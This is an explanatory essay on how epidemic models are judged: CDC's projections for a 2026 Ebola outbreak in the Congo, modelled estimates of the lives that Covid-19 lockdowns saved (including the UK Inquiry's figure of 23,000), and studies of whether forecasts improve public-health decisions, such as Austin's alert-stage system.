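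CDC's projection is very hard to prove wrong from case totals alone, because the same confirmed count is compatible with two different scenarios. If officials missed most cases, the outbreak was large and isolation was poor, roughly as in the 20% scenario, though most simulations in that scenario produced even larger outbreaks. If officials found nearly every case, the outbreak was much smaller and isolation could have been far better, which fits the 50% scenario.

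### The criticism of R0 and behaviour

In June, ECDC warned that CDC's projections might be too high, for two main reasons. It considered the model's R0 of 2.51 relatively high, because researchers had estimated 1.37 (interval 0.85 to 2.02) for an earlier Congolese outbreak of the same virus. The model also left out the precautions people take when they see others fall ill.

Projected growth depends heavily on the choice of R0. With an R0 of 1.37 and 20% of patients isolated, the reproduction number is about 1.1, and six rounds of infection enlarge the outbreak less than twofold instead of 64-fold. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov estimated an R0 of 1.55 for Uganda's 2007 outbreak before control measures. With the same share of patients isolated, that R0 would lead to less than fourfold growth.

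Earlier outbreaks are an uncertain guide, however, and 2.51 was a defensible guess for the spring. An outbreak that reaches thousands of people may have spread faster from the beginning than those that died out after a few dozen cases. Epiforecasts estimated a range of 1.29 to 3.06 for 2026 itself, which includes CDC's value and both of the lower ones. McCabe and colleagues assumed that cases were doubling every 7 to 14 days, based loosely on early genetic data. With 15 days between infections, even the slower rate implies a reproduction number of about 2.1. An R0 of 1.37 would mean doubling roughly every 33 days, and the virus would probably have had to circulate unnoticed since the previous autumn to kill 50 people by late May.

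ECDC's point about behaviour has held up better, because the reported epidemic stopped growing exponentially. Officials confirmed 88 new cases a day between mid-July and late August and 67 a day in October and November. A reproduction number of 2 would have multiplied infections about ninetyfold between 26 August and 2 December. No plausible decline in testing could have hidden such growth, so each patient must have been infecting about one other person on average.

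Transmission was therefore lower than in CDC's model with 20% of patients isolated. People may have started avoiding the sick and changing how they buried the dead, as in Liberia in 2014. More patients may have been isolated than the records suggest, or R0 may have been lower than 2.51 all along. National case counts cannot show which explanation is correct.

They also hide much local variation. WHO's August report compares two successive three-week periods. Confirmed cases fell from 223 to 50 in Mongbwalu, a health zone in Ituri, but rose from 9 to 47 in Wamba, in the neighbouring province of Haut-Uélé. In Bunia, Ituri's capital, cases fell by 7% but deaths rose by 30%, and WHO warned that such an apparent decline may mean only that officials were finding fewer of the patients who survived.

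The early summer counts are even harder to interpret because testing was expanding. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that daily confirmed cases stayed near 35 through June and then surged to a peak of 127 in late July. Part of the surge may have been older infections that were only then detected, and the June plateau may have reflected how many samples the laboratories could handle.

CDC's main practical conclusion depends less on all this than its case numbers do. Isolating more patients reduces transmission whatever R0 is, and Mooring and colleagues advised preparing for a response on the scale of 2014–16. In December, WHO reported active transmission in 44 health zones and said that insecurity was rising. A planner who had dismissed the June projections because the August case count was only 5,514 would have been badly unprepared for the autumn.

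### Later projections

Mwenebitu and colleagues made the opposite error and projected too few cases. They fitted curves to the cumulative count of confirmed cases up to 14 July and extended them by six months. Two of the curves, which level off by design, projected 2,435 and 3,508 cases by 14 January 2027, and the higher interval ended at 4,110. When the paper appeared on 6 October, WHO's count was already 8,728.

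The researchers had fitted the better curve to shorter stretches of the data, and each time it fell short of the 14 July total, by 27% with the least data and 5.6% with the most. A more flexible curve matched the past data more closely and levelled off above 24,000 cases. The data could therefore support a final size of 3,500 or more than 24,000, and Mwenebitu and colleagues said that the curves did not show how large the outbreak would become.

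The third scenario added 47.6 cases a day, the average for the first half of July. It projected 10,839 cases by mid-January, but the outbreak passed that number before December. Its projection for 2 December was about 30% too low, though far closer than either curve's. A curve that must level off can fit a slowing outbreak well and still be useless for planning, because its shape implies that the outbreak will end soon.

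Forecasting where the virus will appear next is a narrower task, and its results are easier to check. In *Planetary Prediction Engine*, Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system in which language models gather data on population, roads and climate and build a prediction model with little human help. Each week for five weeks, the system listed the ten health zones, out of 519 in the Congo, that it ranked most likely to have their first cases the following week. These lists included 15 of the 18 zones that the virus newly reached. The published forecasts of the Congo's national biomedical research institute had included about 73%, or 13 zones. The difference of two zones could easily be luck, but both results are impressive, since ten zones chosen at random would include a given new one only about 2% of the time. A health ministry can use such a list to decide where to send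 its next mobile laboratory, even if nobody knows how many people are infected.

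## Model estimates of the lives lockdowns saved

Officials could count some of the Ebola cases that CDC had projected, but nobody can count how many people would have died of Covid-19 if governments had not locked down in 2020, or had done so a week earlier. Modellers have estimated both numbers. One famous estimate is that control measures prevented about 3 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Another is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England's first wave if lockdown had come a week sooner. Both estimates depend heavily on what the modellers assumed could reduce transmission.

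### Rerunning an epidemic without a decision

Modellers first fit a model to recorded deaths to estimate Rt for each day. Then they change one part of that Rt history and run the model again. To remove a lockdown, they take out the fall in Rt that they attribute to it, and to move the lockdown by a week, they shift that fall by a week. They leave any changes in Rt that they attribute to other causes as they were.

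Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* that England's Rt was 0.68 midway through the first lockdown. While Rt stays below 1, each infection starts a chain of 1/(1 − Rt) infections, counting itself, which is about three at 0.68. The recorded deaths are equally compatible with three assumptions about what Rt would have been without a lockdown. If fear and milder measures had brought it down to 0.9, each chain would have had ten infections, and deaths from that point on would have been about three times as high. If they had brought it down to 0.75, deaths would have been less than 30% higher. If Rt had stayed at its starting value of 2.8, the epidemic would have grown until immunity stopped it, with hundreds of thousands of deaths.

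### The estimate of 3 million

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* in *Nature* in June 2020. They used data up to 4 May from Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They estimated that control measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the work in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

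The team worked backwards from deaths, as modellers later did for Ebola. With a fatality rate of 1% and an average of about 23 days from infection to death, 100 deaths today point to roughly 10,000 infections on a day about three weeks ago. Two rules then linked the infections to government decisions. In simplified form,

```
new infections today = Rt × recent infections, weighted by
                       how infectious those people are today
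Rt = R0 · e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ + a₅x₅)
```

Each x stands for one measure and switches from 0 to 1 on the day a country introduces it. The five measures were self-isolation of the sick, advice to keep a distance, bans on public events, school closures and lockdown. Each a is the strength of a measure, which the team assumed to be about the same in every country, though they allowed the strength of whichever measure came last to vary by country. Countries often introduced several measures within days of each other, so it is impossible to tell from one country's deaths which of them worked. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, explains that the team hoped to separate the effects by comparing countries that had introduced the measures in different orders and on different dates.

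Under the second rule, Rt drops when a measure begins and stays constant until the next one. If people stayed at home because the news from Italy had frightened them, the model could represent that only by increasing the estimated effect of one of the measures. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81%. Their average starting value for Rt was 3.8, so lockdown alone would have reduced it to about 0.7.

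"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" calculated the deaths prevented in 11 countries by rerunning its epidemic model with no measures in place. A much simpler calculation gives a similar result. The countries have about 375 million people, and the estimated 3.1 million prevented deaths plus the 130,000 or so recorded ones equal 0.86% of that population. With a fatality rate of about 1%, this means most people would have caught the virus by early May 2020. The total therefore depends mainly on the fatality rate and on the assumption that nobody would have reacted to overflowing hospitals. It depends very little on the strength of each measure, although estimating that was the hard part of the analysis.

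The estimate of 3.1 million lives saved also combines the effects of all five measures. It includes about 26,000 deaths prevented in Sweden, which had no lockdown. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how dangerous the virus was to a population that did nothing, though it is probably too high because it ignores differences in risk between people. It is a poor estimate of what the stay-at-home orders achieved, because no European population would have carried on as normal through 3 million deaths.

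### Which measure made the difference?

Kristian Soltesz and colleagues reran the Imperial code and published their objections in *Nature* in December 2020 as *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They did not doubt that the measures had reduced transmission, but they argued that the data could not show how much each had contributed. Their best example was Sweden, where Rt also fell and the last measure listed was a ban on public events. The model therefore estimated that this ban reduced transmission about as much in Sweden as lockdown did elsewhere, although it estimated that such bans had very little effect in the other ten countries. A more natural explanation is that Swedes changed their behaviour for reasons that the five measures did not capture.

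In a reply printed with the criticism, Flaxman and colleagues stood by their finding that lockdown had a large effect. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the measures came too close together to identify the effects of the other four. This also weakens the result for lockdown, because lockdown usually came last and some of the fall in transmission credited to it may have been the delayed effect of the earlier measures.

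Vincent Chin and colleagues, including three of the critics who had said that Covid-19 forecasting had failed, tested how much estimates of lockdowns' effects depended on the model. Their 2021 paper, *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, applied three models to 14 European countries. The first was Imperial College's staircase model. The second, which Imperial had used for the United States, tied Rt to people's movements as recorded by their phones. The third combined the two.

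| What could change Rt | Finding on lockdown |
|---|---|
| Start dates of measures | The most effective measure |
| People's movements | Little or no benefit, because Rt was already low when it began |
| Both | No consistent effect, while banning public events helped |

The second model fitted the data best. However, lockdowns work largely by keeping people at home, so a model that already includes movement will show little additional effect from lockdown, even if the order is what kept people there. The timing of the drop in movement is more telling, because in many countries it began before the order. The order could have caused that earlier drop only if people stayed home because they expected it.

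In a commentary on the Imperial paper, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that Rt falls as people become immune, even without interventions, and that a model in which Rt changes only in steps leaves this out. They were right in principle, but the effect was small in the spring of 2020. The Imperial paper estimated that no more than 4% of people in the 11 countries had caught the virus by 4 May, so immunity would have lowered Rt by about 4%, or somewhat more if the most exposed people had caught it first.

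Another, subtler objection is to the assumption that Rt, the average number of people each case infects, stays constant throughout lockdown. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that a lockdown splits the population into people who stay at home and key workers who do not. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 infections are among people at home, who infect 0.5 others each, and 200 are among key workers, who infect 1.1. Rt is then 0.62. After three rounds of infection, most cases are among key workers and Rt has risen to 0.94, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A model with a constant Rt cannot reproduce this fall and rise, so it has to distort another part of the infection curve to match the deaths. Wood and colleagues argue that this is one reason why the Imperial model showed British infections surging until the day lockdown was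 ordered.

### More countries and more measures

Data from more countries can help separate the effects of measures that a small group of countries introduced together. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) used cases as well as deaths from 41 countries to study the parts of "lockdown" separately. They estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people cut transmission by 42%, closing schools and universities by 38%, and closing most non-essential businesses that serve customers in person by 27%. Adding a stay-at-home order to these measures cut it by a further 13%, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

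These effects multiply, so after the first three measures 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73, or 26%, of transmission remains, which would bring an R0 of 2.8 down to about 0.74. Adding a stay-at-home order, with its 13% reduction, would lower it to 0.64. The whole package cuts transmission by 77%, close to the 81% that Flaxman and colleagues had credited to lockdown. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from different definitions of "lockdown". Ferguson notes that Denmark's lockdown banned public gatherings of more than ten people and Britain's banned those of more than two. For a minister deciding whether to add a stay-at-home order to existing closures, the 13% is the relevant estimate, and the 81% would greatly overstate the order's effect.

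Brauner and colleagues varied their data and assumptions in about 200 ways, and the ranking of the measures stayed mostly the same. But they too had to attribute the effects of people's voluntary caution to whichever measures began at about the same time. Adding countries does not solve this problem if governments everywhere acted just as their citizens became alarmed.

Members of both teams then worked together on Europe's second wave. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, used regional data on 17 measures and a more flexible model, in which transmission could drift between policy changes. Closing schools and businesses helped less than it had in the spring, probably because distancing and other precautions had already made them safer. The new estimates predicted transmission in the third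 wave better than the first-wave estimates did, which is a much stronger test than matching past deaths. Because a measure's effect can change between waves, estimates from one pandemic may not hold in the next.

### Studies without a transmission model

Economists and statisticians often compare places or dates instead of simulating an epidemic. In one such study, published in *Nature* alongside the Imperial paper, Solomon Hsiang and colleagues examined how the growth of cases changed after about 1,700 measures in six countries, including China, Italy and the United States. They concluded that the measures had prevented or delayed about 61 million confirmed cases. They assumed that cases would otherwise have kept growing at about 38% a day, doubling roughly every two days. British hospital admissions doubled about every four days, so much of that early growth in cases probably came from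 expanding testing. Although the researchers did not use a transmission model, they still assumed that nobody would have reacted to the epidemic without the measures.

Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, two economists at the University of Chicago, found a better way to separate the effect of orders from the effect of fear. They used phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of a boundary, where the rules differed but the news and the local outbreak were much the same. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. This is good evidence that most of the early change in American behaviour was voluntary. The orders' share of the infections prevented may differ from their share of the fall in visits, because visits to shops are a small part of transmission and some people may have stayed in because an order elsewhere had alarmed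 them.

*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to the same American data, with quite different results. Methods without a comparison group gave larger estimates of policy effects because those estimates included voluntary changes in behaviour. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* (Hunter, Colón-González and colleagues, 2021) found fewer cases after limits on mass gatherings and the first business closures, but no clear further drop after stay-at-home orders.

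The lowest estimates come from Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, who pooled studies of this kind and excluded transmission models. In 2022 they reported that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had reduced Covid-19 deaths in Europe and the United States by 0.2%, and in a later version by 3.2%. They compared governments that issued orders with governments that mostly issued recommendations, while the Imperial estimate of 3 million lives saved compared governments that acted with a population that ignored the virus. Both estimates could be roughly right if recommendations and fear saved most of those lives. The 3.2% may still be too low, because governments tended to impose the strictest rules where the epidemic was worst, which makes strict rules look less effective than they were.

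*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical public health interventions against COVID-19* pooled five studies of lockdown and found that it reduced the daily growth of cases by 4.32%. However, differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.9% of the variation in their results, so the average is not a reliable estimate for any particular country. Randomised trials of individual measures would have been more informative, but few researchers ran them. By April 2022, researchers had registered 3,571 trials of Covid-19 drugs and only 35 of other measures, according to *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*.

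### What a week's delay costs

Estimates of the effect of changing a lockdown's date should be more reliable than estimates of the effect of removing it, because they alter less of what happened. If infections double every T days, delaying the lockdown by a week multiplies them by 2^(7/T). Starting it a week earlier divides them by the same number, provided that everything afterwards happens as it did, but from a lower starting point.

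| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Fewer deaths if all measures come a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0-fold | 80% |
| 4 days | 3.4-fold | 70% |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 62% |
| 7 days | 2.0-fold | 50% |
| 14 days | 1.4-fold | 29% |

Ferguson thinks the three-day doubling time Vallance gave MPs was too short. Recorded British cases rose from 319 to 1,543 between 9 and 16 March, which implies a doubling time of about three days, but testing was expanding rapidly that week. The number of newly diagnosed patients in English hospitals implies 4.2 days. In June 2020 Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that acting a week earlier might have halved deaths, an estimate he later described as deliberately conservative.

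### Where the 23,000 came from

In November 2025 the executive summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced England's deaths up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The number soon appeared in headlines as far away as Hong Kong, where RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) attributed those deaths to the delay in locking down.

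The source is a compartmental model by Knock and colleagues, another Imperial team that included Ferguson. It covers England's seven health service regions, with separate compartments for care homes and each stage of hospital treatment. The team fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, swab tests and antibody surveys, then used it to simulate the first lockdown starting on different dates.

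| First lockdown | Deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| On 23 March | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The difference between the first two rows is 23,000 deaths. Subtracting the ends of the interval from the same 48,600 gives a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths prevented. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), which used an earlier version of the model, put the first two figures at 15,700 and 36,700, a difference of 21,000. The estimate of lives saved therefore rose by only 2,000 between versions, but the percentage reduction in deaths fell from 57% to 47%.

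The Inquiry's 48% appears in Ferguson's statement, where it refers to deaths up to the end of November. England had recorded more than 66,000 deaths by then, and 48% of that is over 30,000. The 23,000 fits only the period to 1 July, for which the published figures give 47%. The slip makes little difference to the headline, but it affects how the estimate can be explained. Ferguson says the saving was not much larger because the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a milder spring, which cannot explain a figure that stops in July.

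A 47% reduction in deaths, or 23,000 fewer, from locking down a week earlier corresponds to infections doubling every seven or eight days, about half as fast as hospital data implied. A four-day doubling time would give a 70% reduction, or 34,000 fewer deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate study based on confirmed cases, also estimated that there would have been about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. Care homes may explain part of the gap between the two estimates, because Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising during lockdown, so an earlier start would have helped residents less. The hospital data and the separate study still suggest that 23,000 may be too low.

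### What the estimate holds fixed

There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. In the Knock model, transmission outside care homes can change direction only on 12 dates, which the team chose to match government announcements. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model, replaced the 12 dates with a smooth curve that could bend at any time to fit the data, and corrected two of the delays. In their version, Rt was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown order. They concluded there was "no sound basis" for using the original model to estimate deaths under a different lockdown date.

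They also found weaknesses that a smoother curve does not fix. The contact rates came from a survey of 1,011 British participants, of whom seven were aged 75 to 80 and none were older, although older people accounted for most of the deaths. The model left out infection within hospitals. It also had no separate term for the weather or fear, so if either reduced transmission in late March, the rerun moves that effect a week earlier along with the lockdown.

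Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used deaths alone to reach a similar conclusion, that infections probably peaked before the lockdown. Deaths in English hospitals peaked on 8 April, 16 days after Johnson announced the lockdown, but the average time from infection to death was more than three weeks. If infections had peaked on the day of the announcement, deaths should have peaked in mid-April.

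Hospital admissions limit how early infections could have started to fall. English hospitals diagnosed 2,836 patients in the week from 16 March and 9,117 the week after. Ferguson estimated that these patients had caught the virus about nine days earlier, so infections were still rising steeply in the week of 14 to 20 March. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that infections started to fall in the last few days before the lockdown order, after the government had asked people to avoid contact and as it was closing schools and pubs.

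Such an early turn would not make the lockdown useless, since an Rt of 0.68 ends an epidemic much faster than one of 0.9. But it does affect how many lives locking down a week earlier would have saved. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the Inquiry's summary of that estimate in a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the finding. Its second criticism was more serious: the 23,000 did not measure what the summary said it did, because the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the mandatory lockdown, as Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator.

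In the model's alternative history, therefore, the government asks people to avoid non-essential contact on 9 March and orders them to stay at home on 16 March. The summary described only the order. If the government had still made the request on 16 March but issued the order the same day, the number of deaths avoided would have depended on how fast infections grew between 16 and 23 March. If the request had already lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, the table of delays gives a 29% reduction, or about 14,000 deaths. If the request had slowed growth less, the reduction would have been larger.

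The model also assumes that people would have responded to the request on 9 March as they did a week later. England had recorded its first Covid-19 death on 5 March, and Italy's national lockdown began only on 10 March. People may well have taken the request less seriously on 9 March, when the danger seemed more remote.

The Inquiry accepted the first criticism. *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the reply from the Inquiry's secretary, concedes that "established" was too definitive and notes that the full report had used "estimated" and "could have". Connah promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He did not accept the second criticism, writing that the paper had not made clear that voluntary measures were moved too, and that the regulator's clarification "does not change the position". Hallett's finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier rested on all the evidence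 and does not depend on the number. But even if the paper was unclear, the number cannot be the effect of the mandatory order alone, because the voluntary measures were also moved.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics and longstanding critics of lockdowns, went further, arguing that the Inquiry had turned a "what if" into a historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They are right that nobody can test the assumptions about how people would have behaved, but wrong that the modelling never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, since *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021. Their objection that the model mixes legal restrictions with voluntary change is the regulator's second point, and it affects only how much of the benefit is credited to each. Even in Wood's reconstruction, infections were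 growing in early March, so if the public had responded in the same way, issuing both the request and the order earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, whichever did more to stop the growth.

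## Studies of whether forecasts improve decisions

A forecast improves a decision only if the planner would otherwise have done something worse. A hospital that was already going to open extra beds gains nothing from a better forecast, but even a mediocre forecast could help a lot if the hospital was about to close them. Forecasters have scored millions of predictions for accuracy, but researchers have seldom studied how people used them. The main studies are simulations, surveys and an account of one city's experience, and none is a randomised trial.

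### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a hospital can prepare surge beds for $1 million. If a large wave comes, the beds avert $8 million in losses, including a value for patients' lives. If no wave comes, the money is wasted. Let C be the cost, L the avoidable loss and p the probability of a wave. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The hospital should therefore prepare when

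```
p · L > C,   that is,   p > C/L
```

The threshold for preparing here is a 12.5% risk. At a 20% risk, waiting costs $1.6 million on average, so the hospital should prepare, even though the wave probably won't come. If a better model puts the risk at 15%, waiting still costs $1.2 million on average and the decision is the same, so the improvement is worth nothing to this hospital. A forecast of 10% would have changed the decision because it falls below the threshold.

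Now suppose that 20% is the average risk over many winters, and that new models can tell riskier winters from safer ones.

| | Risk in half of winters | Risk in the other half | When to prepare | Average cost per winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present forecast | 20% | 20% | Always | $1 million |
| Model A | 25% | 15% | Always | $1 million |
| Model B | 35% | 5% | In riskier winters | $0.7 million |

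Model A would get a better accuracy score than the present forecast, but it saves no money. Model B saves $300,000 a winter because some of its forecasts fall on the other side of the threshold from the present forecast's. A perfect forecast would save $800,000, since the hospital would pay for beds only in the one winter in five when it needed them.

The rule depends on L as much as on p. L is the loss that the beds would avert, which may be much less than the damage the wave would do. If the hospital is short of nurses and the beds avert only $4 million in losses, the threshold doubles to 25% and a 20% risk no longer justifies the expense. L can't be read from a forecast of admissions and requires a counterfactual estimate, which is difficult to make.

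The same reasoning applies to how many beds a hospital should prepare. The hundredth bed is worth having if the chance that at least 100 patients will need one is greater than C/L. If C/L is 12.5%, the hospital should prepare for the 87.5th percentile of the forecast, and the median is irrelevant. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, explain that the weighted interval score in effect averages over many imaginary planners, each with a different ratio of cost to loss. Its designers chose the weights for statistical reasons, not to suit any particular health decision. A model can therefore have the best score and still be a poor guide for a hospital that needs only the upper end of the forecast.

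### Scoring forecasts by how they would have shared out supplies

Gerding and colleagues designed a score for forecasts used to divide a fixed stock of supplies among several places. The best division according to a forecast makes a shortage equally likely everywhere. Once the real need is known, the score is the number of patients who went without supplies but would have received them if the planner had known the need in advance.

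If two cities share 100 ventilators and their forecast needs average 10 and 40, they should get 20 and 80, provided both forecasts have the same shape. (The paper's example, from which these numbers are scaled up, uses exponential distributions.) If the real needs turn out to be 10 and 100, twenty patients in the larger city go without. Ten would have gone without under any division, so the score is 10. Forecasts of 20 and 80 would have had the same score despite being twice as high, because the division depends only on the proportion between the two forecasts.

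Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of US hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave, assuming a national stock large enough for 15,000 patients. The table shows averages over 13 weeks, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Avoidable shortage (patients) | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast hub's main ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Equal share per resident, no forecast | 464 | – |
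| Entry with the best interval score | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline model | 594 | 93 |
| Entry with the worst interval score | 1,473 | 155 |

No individual model did better than dividing the stock by population. The ensemble did, but by only 75 patients, or 0.5% of the stock. In some of the 13 weeks, there was so much or so little to share that the division hardly mattered, which shrinks the average difference. But in the week of 3 January 2022, near the national peak, the ensemble scored 873 and dividing by population scored 865.

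The two scores could also rank models very differently. Of ten models forecasting for 3 January, one had the second-best interval score but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were close to actual admissions in many states, but allocations based on them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The model with the best allocation score forecast too few admissions almost everywhere, but its proportions between states were roughly right.

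The allocations in this study were hypothetical. It assumes that every admission needs one unit and that officials would follow the forecast blindly, and it ignores transport. The teams did not know their forecasts would be scored this way, and might have submitted different ones if they had. Still, dividing supplies by population is a strong baseline that needs no forecast and is easy to defend in public, and evaluators should include it whenever they claim that forecasts help with allocation.

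### Austin's alert stages

Officials in Austin, Texas, used a model to decide in advance when to tighten or relax Covid-19 measures. From May 2020 the city had four alert stages, from blue (masks and distancing recommended) through yellow and orange to red (a stay-at-home order). It changed stage when the seven-day average of new Covid-19 hospital admissions crossed a threshold. This kind of trigger policy needs no long-range forecast, because the model is used only to set the thresholds, and it adjusts to changes in people's behaviour as soon as those changes show up in admissions.

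In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) set the thresholds by running a compartmental model of the Austin area 300 times with different random events and parameters. They then searched for the thresholds that kept intensive care within its 331 beds in at least 95% of the runs at the lowest total cost. For the winter of 2020–21, these were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The team tested these thresholds and four alternatives on 300 new runs.

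| What triggers the stages | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Admissions, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| Admissions, set to protect hospital beds in general | 0 | 20% |
| Share of intensive care beds occupied, based on a French system | 39 | 38% |
| New cases, based on a Harvard proposal | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than Austin's on both counts. Intensive care fills up some time after admissions rise, so a rule based on occupied beds tightens restrictions too late and then requires a longer lockdown. This result probably holds beyond Austin, but the exact numbers are biased towards Austin's system because Yang and colleagues tested all five systems in the model they had used to design it.

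This calculation treated each day in a stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below, so one red day equalled ten orange ones. That ratio was chosen rather than estimated from measurements of lost wages or missed schooling, and a different ratio could give different thresholds.

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated and lowered the orange and red thresholds. The city entered red on 23 December, and on 12 January intensive care peaked just below 200 patients. Forecasting had little to do with this success, since even with a perfect transmission model the city would have acted too late if the team had kept using the old bed count.

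By 22 March 2021 Austin's main county had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues, who include the designers of Austin's alert system and the city's mayor at the time, present the lower death rate as a by-product of the system. *Disproportionate impacts of COVID-19 in a large US city* makes it harder to tell how much credit the system deserves. It estimates that 23.7% of the county's residents had caught the virus by June 2021, against 32% of Texans. At the state's ratio of deaths to infections, the county would have had about 119 deaths per 100,000. A lower infection rate therefore explains only about half of the gap, and differences in who caught the virus, or in the care they received, must explain the rest. The county also had a higher infection rate than the state until late September 2020, although the alert system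 had been running since May.

The city also used three-week forecasts of hospital demand, which Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*. A commentary, *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, praises the team for asking officials what they needed and then forecasting that: admissions, occupied beds and intensive care. This is a sensible way to make forecasts useful, but we can't tell how much they helped because we don't know what would have happened in Austin without them.

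### What health officials use

Surveys of officials suggest that many of them made little use of models before the pandemic. For *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling*, Doms, Kramer and Shaman (2018) invited members of three American public health organisations to take a survey in 2015, and only 39 people responded. Of these, 18 (46%) used models in their work, 25 knew that influenza forecasts existed and eight had direct contact with modellers. With so few responses, the true share of practitioners who used models could easily have been 30% or 60%. It was probably towards the lower end, since people who care about models are more likely to answer questions about them.

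CDC used its influenza forecasts mostly for communication. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agency included them in talking points for partners, weekly summaries for its leaders and messages to the public. The paper describes staffing hospitals, distributing drugs and closing schools as possible uses. It also states that no quantifiable data existed on how people used the results, six years after the forecasting contest began.

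Whether forecasts improve decisions is hard to study, partly because researchers know little about how officials decide. Morgan (2019), in *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses*, calls the process "not well described" and says that officials without good data usually rely on their own experience and that of experts they consult. Relying on experience may not be much of a handicap. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) found that models and experts predicted about equally well, although no single expert was consistently better than the models. A model that agrees with the experts may not change any decisions, but a health ministry can run a model every week more easily than it can interview a panel.

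A randomised trial could test the value of forecasts. Researchers could randomly choose half of a country's health departments, send them weekly forecasts, and compare their shortages and wasted supplies with those of the other half. Such a trial would be practical because the influenza season comes every year and the forecasts already exist. Withholding them from some departments for one winter would do little harm if departments use them as rarely as the surveys suggest. If a department that uses forecasts copes well, the reason may be good management rather than the forecasts, and without a trial it is hard to tell which.

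### Choosing when models disagree

Officials who consult several models often get conflicting results. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tested a structured way of handling such conflicts. They asked 16 teams, with 17 models, when an American county of 100,000 people should reopen its non-essential workplaces after the first wave. Each team submitted probabilities for infections, deaths, peak hospital demand, the chance of a new outbreak and days of closure. The organisers then showed all the teams the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous group, and led a discussion. The teams revised their work, and the organisers averaged the probabilities with equal weights.

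The discussion showed that some apparent scientific disagreements were misunderstandings. In the first round, the teams gave very different answers when asked how many days workplaces would be closed if they stayed closed throughout, because some counted from the start of the projection and others from the first stay-at-home order. In the second round, they all agreed.

| When workplaces reopen | Median infections in six months | Median days closed |
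|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8,500 | 184 |
| When cases fall to 5% of their peak | 16,400 | 129 |
| Two weeks after the peak | 26,000 | 96 |
| At once | 48,100 | 0 |

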